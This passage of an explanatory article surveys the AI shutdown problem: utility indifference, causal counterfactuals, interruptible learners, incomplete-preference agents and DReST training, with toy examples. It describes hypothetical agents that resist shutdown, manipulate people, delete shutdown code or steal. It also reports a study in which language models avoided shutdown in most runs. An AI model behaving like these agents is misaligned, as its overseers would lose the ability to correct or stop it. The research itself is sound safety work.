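| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

If an action leads to no press, making 10 paperclips would have been better with the button fixed as unpressed. If it leads to a press, shutting down at once would have been better with the button fixed as pressed, so no single action is stable. The agent instead shuts down at once half the time and makes 10 paperclips the other half. This makes a press 50% likely, and both actions score 5. Destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the agent does neither.

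The mixture does badly in practice because both of its outcomes are worth 0. Either the agent shuts down at once, with the button unpressed and no paperclips made, or it makes 10 paperclips and somebody presses the button. A commenter on Olah and Taylor's post found a milder gap between credited and actual value in a ten-step version, where the rule credits the agent with about 5.6 units but the agent gets about 1.1.

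Cutting the button off from its causes also makes the agent ignore warnings. Another commenter gave the example of an agent that sees a coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody presses the button if the coin lands heads. A paperclip is worth 10 with a press and nothing without one, while a staple is worth 8 without a press. An agent that followed the coin would average 9. Under the rule, the agent treats the button as set by some outside force, so it ignores the coin and always makes a paperclip, for an average of 5. Someone replied that this is what the designers had asked for, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button. The commenter answered that designers also want an agent to start limiting the damage when it sees its operators preparing to shut it down. An agent can meet the conditions of the switch problem without being able to do this.

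The causal form does maintain its shutdown machinery. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, an independent reinvention of this form with the chance of a press fixed at 50%, describes an agent that must repair a circuit breaker before its stop button will work. If the agent assumes that nobody will press the button, it considers the repair a waste of time. If it assumes a 50% chance, it will accept a small loss to make the repair, and another to find out whether someone has pressed the button. It doesn't try to press the button itself, but if someone leaves the button on the floor, it won't avoid stepping on it.

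Carey and Everitt (2023) confirm the advantage formally in *Human Control*. They ask when an agent obeys a shutdown instruction, ensures that its overseer gives one whenever it is needed, and can always be shut down without doing harm. Their proof for the compensated agent has to assume that none of its earlier actions will leave it unable to obey. Their proof for the causal form only has to assume that some obedient policy exists, because the agent has a reason to choose early actions that keep obedience possible, and so avoids building subagents that cannot be shut down. Both proofs also assume that an agent with no interest in influencing the instruction will leave its overseer alert and informed enough to give the right one, although the causal form gives the agent no incentive to inform anyone.

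### Two failures of the causal form

Taylor (2016), in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, replaced the do() operator with a physical mechanism to see what such an agent would do. Someone rolls a three-sided die to determine whether an invisible mechanism interferes with the button. With a very small probability ε, the mechanism jams the button so that it can't go down, and with the same probability it pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but not the result of the die. Its utility is half of U_X if the mechanism jams the button, half of U_Y if the mechanism pushes it, and zero otherwise.

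The agent has no reason to push the button or guard it, because doing either makes no difference in the only worlds that count in its decision. Until a press is possible, it pursues the average of U_X and U_Y. It gathers resources and puts off important decisions, since it will soon learn which function to follow.

Armstrong gives an example where a similar method works. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It soon learns to give everyone a wristband. Human staff check the age of a random 1% of guests. If the reward for drinks counts only those guests and depends on their real age, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

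Taylor's first objection is that the agent makes bad bets. In the worlds it cares about, the button's position doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it. If somebody is pushing the button, and money increases U_X but not U_Y, the agent will bet everything it has on the button staying up, because U_X counts only in worlds where the button is jammed. Armstrong proved that this problem depends little on the particular mechanism. An agent that cannot influence an event and values every outcome containing it equally behaves exactly like an agent that believes the event is impossible. Taylor's agent assigns zero value to every world in which the button works normally, so it acts as if the button never does. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a more general conflict between indifference to shutdown and a condition called "sane pure bets", which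 requires that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

Taylor credits the other objection to Yudkowsky. If people push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Suppose they push the button 10% of the time, and bombing would reduce U_X from 100 to 0. In worlds where the button is jammed, the agent expects a U_X of 90. If it gives up 5 units to make sure nobody will use bombs, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically, it expects 95. The agent can't tell whether the button will jam, so it manipulates people in every world, including the overwhelming majority where the button would have worked. Its designers could tell people never to use bombs, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic.

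Taylor traces both failures to the agent's disregard for almost everything that is likely to happen. She thought a better method would avoid causal counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one existed. Armstrong's *Translation counterfactual* proposes another way to keep the agent's chance of adopting U_Y fixed, which is to change how often it obeys the button. Suppose a press was 50% likely and the agent's action raises this to 75%. The agent then adopts U_Y after only two in three presses, so its chance of adopting U_Y is still 50%. Its predictions remain accurate, but it ignores a third of presses.

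## Whether the problem is still unsolved

Arbital calls the switch problem open because every formula it examines fails in some way. The agent must keep its shutdown behaviour (Goal 1) and leave the button alone (Goal 2). A formula that achieves one goal tends to fail at the other, or makes the agent ignore most of what is likely to happen. The article's objection to the causal formula by Olah and Taylor is only a "current suspicion" that the agent would treat the real world as all but impossible.

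### Learners that ignore interruptions

The closest thing to a success is Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Such an agent is interruptible if operators can interrupt it, for example by pressing a button that makes it output zeros for three rounds, and it does not learn to prevent them from doing so.

Suppose a robot can take a short corridor to a room where its best action earns 10, or a long corridor to a room where it earns 8. In the first room, operators interrupt it half the time by forcing it to output zeros, which earns nothing. With Q-learning, a standard method, the robot values a room by the best action available there. It learns that outputting zeros earns nothing, but still values the first room at 10 and keeps taking the short corridor. With SARSA, a closely related method, the robot uses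 the action that actually followed, even if it was forced. It then values the first room at about 5, so it learns to take the long corridor and avoid its operators.

Orseau and Armstrong corrected SARSA by making an interrupted agent update as if it had received the reward it expected from its best action. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner, needs no such correction because it plans as if it will always take the best action in the future. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that, in some respects, interrupted learners of all three kinds still approach optimal behaviour in the long run.

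Journalists reported this as a general method for building off-switches into AI. Arbital says it is not one, and that neither researcher is known to have claimed it was. The agents in the proofs cannot examine or rewrite their own code, so the result addresses only Goal 2. The result also depends on what Arbital calls "a particular kind of blindness". A Q-learner ignores interruptions because its method cannot represent the possibility that it will fail to take its best action. A general intelligence could work out from its knowledge of the world that being switched off would reduce its reward, even before anyone had interrupted it.

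### Humility and its symptoms

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the more ambitious aim of building an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. The agent would regard itself as incomplete and possibly wrong in ways it cannot detect, and would want outsiders to be able to correct it.

Ordinary uncertainty about goals does not produce this attitude. Arbital's article on corrigibility gives the example of an agent that wants to make people happy and has narrowed its options to giving them an opiate or a stimulant. When people resist the opiate, the agent takes this as evidence for the stimulant and gives them that instead. It still resists being switched off, because neither of its hypotheses allows for the possibility that its programmers defined happiness wrongly. A more capable agent, told that its true goal depends on its programmers, might take them apart to learn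 everything about them and then carry on without them.

Arbital describes the hard problem as interesting because it may have a simple solution. Human values are complicated, but the principle of deferring to an outside corrector might be the same even if aliens were building the AI. An agent might learn this principle by imagining that it was building its own AI and could make mistakes, then asking how it would want that AI to behave.

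If nobody can state the principle of general humility formally, designers would have to rely on training, and an agent that seemed humble while it was weak might reinterpret what it had learned once it became more intelligent. Arbital therefore treats general humility as a second line of defence, behind particular safeguards such as a suspend button.

A reader commenting on Arbital's main article objected that utility indifference addresses only "some of the symptoms of the underlying issue" and leaves out the humility that was supposed to motivate the work. The reader thought it would be more natural to solve the switch problem through a principled treatment of uncertainty about values, or by having the agent adopt its users' own preferences about shutdown and self-modification. The reader expected that either approach would probably work if researchers could solve the rest of the AI control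 problem. This is a fair criticism of how Arbital motivates indifference, but it is a weaker reason to give up on the button, which is mainly useful when the rest of the control problem has not gone as planned.

### The problem restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lead author on the 2015 paper, discuss the problem again in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the relevant passages. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the button problem as a conversation with a computer scientist whose proposals keep failing. They report that MIRI ran workshops on it with participants including mathematicians, one of them a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". They add that the workshops didn't exhaust the subject, which has received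 far less effort than string theory.

They now wish they had called it something like the "preference-learning problem", since they meant the button as the simplest case of an agent learning what people want. Besides the two difficulties that such learning shares with the button, the supplement describes a subtler failure. The agent predicts what it would eventually conclude from observing people, adopts that conclusion at once, and then ignores them when they protest that the learning process itself contains a mistake.

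Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a simple mathematical model would probably reflect a natural design for a correctable mind if one existed. They take the failures in toy models as a sign of worse trouble in real systems. Several commenters thought this inference too strong, because the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility. One said that justifying the book's confidence would take something like twenty such papers, each weakening the assumptions and showing how to avoid the impossibility results.

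Another participant, Max Harms, has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. A nearly corrigible agent might then become fully corrigible, but the usual incentives to gain power and avoid shutdown would work against this. Harms does not know which effect is stronger and thinks researchers would have to test it, which he considers very risky.

### Compensation at the moment of the press

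A commenter on the same post argued that the narrow problem already had a solution and wondered why the book implied it was open. The proposal, which the commenter recognised as very similar to Armstrong's, is to calculate the compensation when somebody presses the button, based on the circumstances at that moment.

In the commenter's example, Bob is travelling to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes by whatever amount keeps his expected reward the same. If this happens at 10 p.m., when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he earns £90 at the cathedral instead of £100 at the bridge, and a payment of £10 makes up the difference. So Bob gains nothing by pressing the button himself or by keeping it from Alice.

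The timing also prevents the outcome pump. Suppose Bob earns £100 if the road to the bridge is clear and £60 if it is jammed, and the two are equally likely. On average he expects £80. If he arranges for a press whenever the road is jammed, the payment only brings his reward up to the £60 he could still have earned at the bridge, so he still expects £80. The compensated agent in the 2015 paper would count only the clear road and expect £100.

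This meets Goal 2, but the commenter's own account shows why it fails Goal 1. If Bob could take a route that passed close to both destinations and took one extra minute, he would earn £99 whether or not Alice pressed the button. He therefore takes the fastest route to the bridge and won't spend even a second preparing for a press. The commenter mentions this to show how complete Bob's indifference is, but the same defect made Arbital's compensated agent delete its shutdown code.

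Suppose Bob could travel a second faster by throwing away the radio receiver that signals when Alice presses the button. He will do so if his pay makes up for any loss from missing the signal. If his pay covers only the difference in travel time, he has a reason to keep the receiver. But whenever he doubts that it works, he also has a reason to stop Alice pressing the button, because he might miss the signal and end up at a bridge that no longer earns him anything. The supplement also requires Goal 1, so the commenter has solved only part of the problem.

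### Agents that do not rank every outcome

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, John Wentworth explains why adjusting a utility function keeps failing. Suppose that without a press the agent can make 100 or 110 paperclips, and that with a press it shuts down. It should be willing to use some resources to get 110 paperclips instead of 100, but none to cause or prevent shutdown. If this is because it values shutdown the same as either outcome, it must also value 100 and 110 paperclips equally, which contradicts its preference for 110. The agent's preferences must therefore be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor values both equally. Compensation avoids the contradiction only by letting the value of shutdown change with the circumstances.

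Thornley's 2024 theorems support the same conclusion. The first shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of one button state will try to bring that state about. The second shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be neutral about the button's state. For example, suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five of them in either a short or a long life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six. According to the third, the more an agent values later gains, the more it will give up early on to control the button.

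Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. An AI that cared about human preferences could likewise take a request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad argues that using the theorem to predict catastrophe requires also assuming that the agent cares little about what people want. Thornley, however, thinks it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences.

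Experiments on language models haven't settled this. Thorstad discusses a Palisade study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next one would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining to them how to let the shutdown happen. In the LessWrong discussion, a Palisade employee replied that confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because moving the instructions to the developer's prompt increased resistance.

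### Preferences between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. The agent has preferences between many lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

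On Thornley's account, random choice would not lead the agent to resist shutdown half the time. A competent agent in the real world can rarely be certain how long it will run, so each action leaves it with some chance of every length. He argues that the agent will then not give anything up to change those chances, just as somebody with no preference between ice-cream flavours would not bribe the seller to make one more likely. He calls this property neutrality, and illustrates it with an agent that cares only about paperclips.

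| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. The neutral agent compares the options one length at a time, finds that resisting loses a paperclip at both lengths, and allows shutdown. In a stronger form of the proposal, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. It acts as if it cannot change the odds of shutdown, whereas Armstrong's agent acts as if shutdown will never happen.

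The argument assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley considers an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It has no better use for its resources, so neutrality doesn't stop it. The suggested remedy is to provide several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. This helps less with shutdown code, because each additional mechanism takes up memory. If deleting the code frees memory that the agent can use however long it runs, a neutral agent will favour deleting it. If the code breaks, the agent won't give up resources for a repair that only changes when it shuts down. Thornley's aim here is narrower than Arbital's, because he sets aside the requirement that an agent repair safety measures.

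Treating the odds as fixed also brings back the outcome pump. Suppose an agent will make $2 whatever happens, and a coin toss decides whether it could make $3 more. There is a 50% chance that the toss goes badly and shutdown comes late, a 40% chance that the toss goes well but its operators shut it down before it can collect, and a 10% chance that it collects the extra $3 before a late shutdown. Given a late shutdown, it expects $2.50. Beforehand, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only when the toss goes well. This raises its chance of collecting to 40% and its expected earnings given a late shutdown to $3.33. An early shutdown still leaves it with $2, so it builds the robot if it is free. If early and late shutdown count equally, it will pay up to about 42 cents. Thornley expects such schemes to cost too much in most cases, or to be so cheap and crude that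 operators notice them.

Wentworth raised a different worry, that an agent with incomplete preferences may come to act as if they were complete. The agent could cause the shutdown button to be pressed in some worlds where it would have made 100 paperclips, and prevent a press in equally many worlds where it can then make 110. The overall chance of a press stays the same, but the agent has taken the choice away from its operators. Thornley replied that this process can create a preference where the agent had none but cannot reverse one it already has, and the agent already prefers not to resist when resisting means giving something up. Wentworth was fairly optimistic too, but warned that choosing a different decision rule would not be enough alone.

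### Training neutral agents

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function, DReST, for training such agents. It reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Since the agent cannot remember which lengths it chose before, its best policy is to choose lengths at random.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to larger learning agents and language models. In the grid worlds, an agent moves around collecting coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. The researchers measure neutrality by

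−Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length),

which for two lengths is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the coins available in a game of a given length that the agent collects, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Agents trained with DReST scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm.

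The researchers then gave language models an unfamiliar kind of task, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training roughly halved Qwen's average probability of paying, from 0.62 to 0.30, and lowered Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. The training clearly carried over to the new task, but both models would still sometimes pay, which a fully neutral agent would never do.

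Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more and lets it collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while one trained with DReST does so only about half the time. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each game only with others of the same length. The loss could be arbitrarily large, since a designer could add any number of coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game.

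Outside such games, uncertainty about shutdown removes most of the random choice, but the agent still ignores how its actions affect the length of its life. In Thornley's example, an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft only $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but answers that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.
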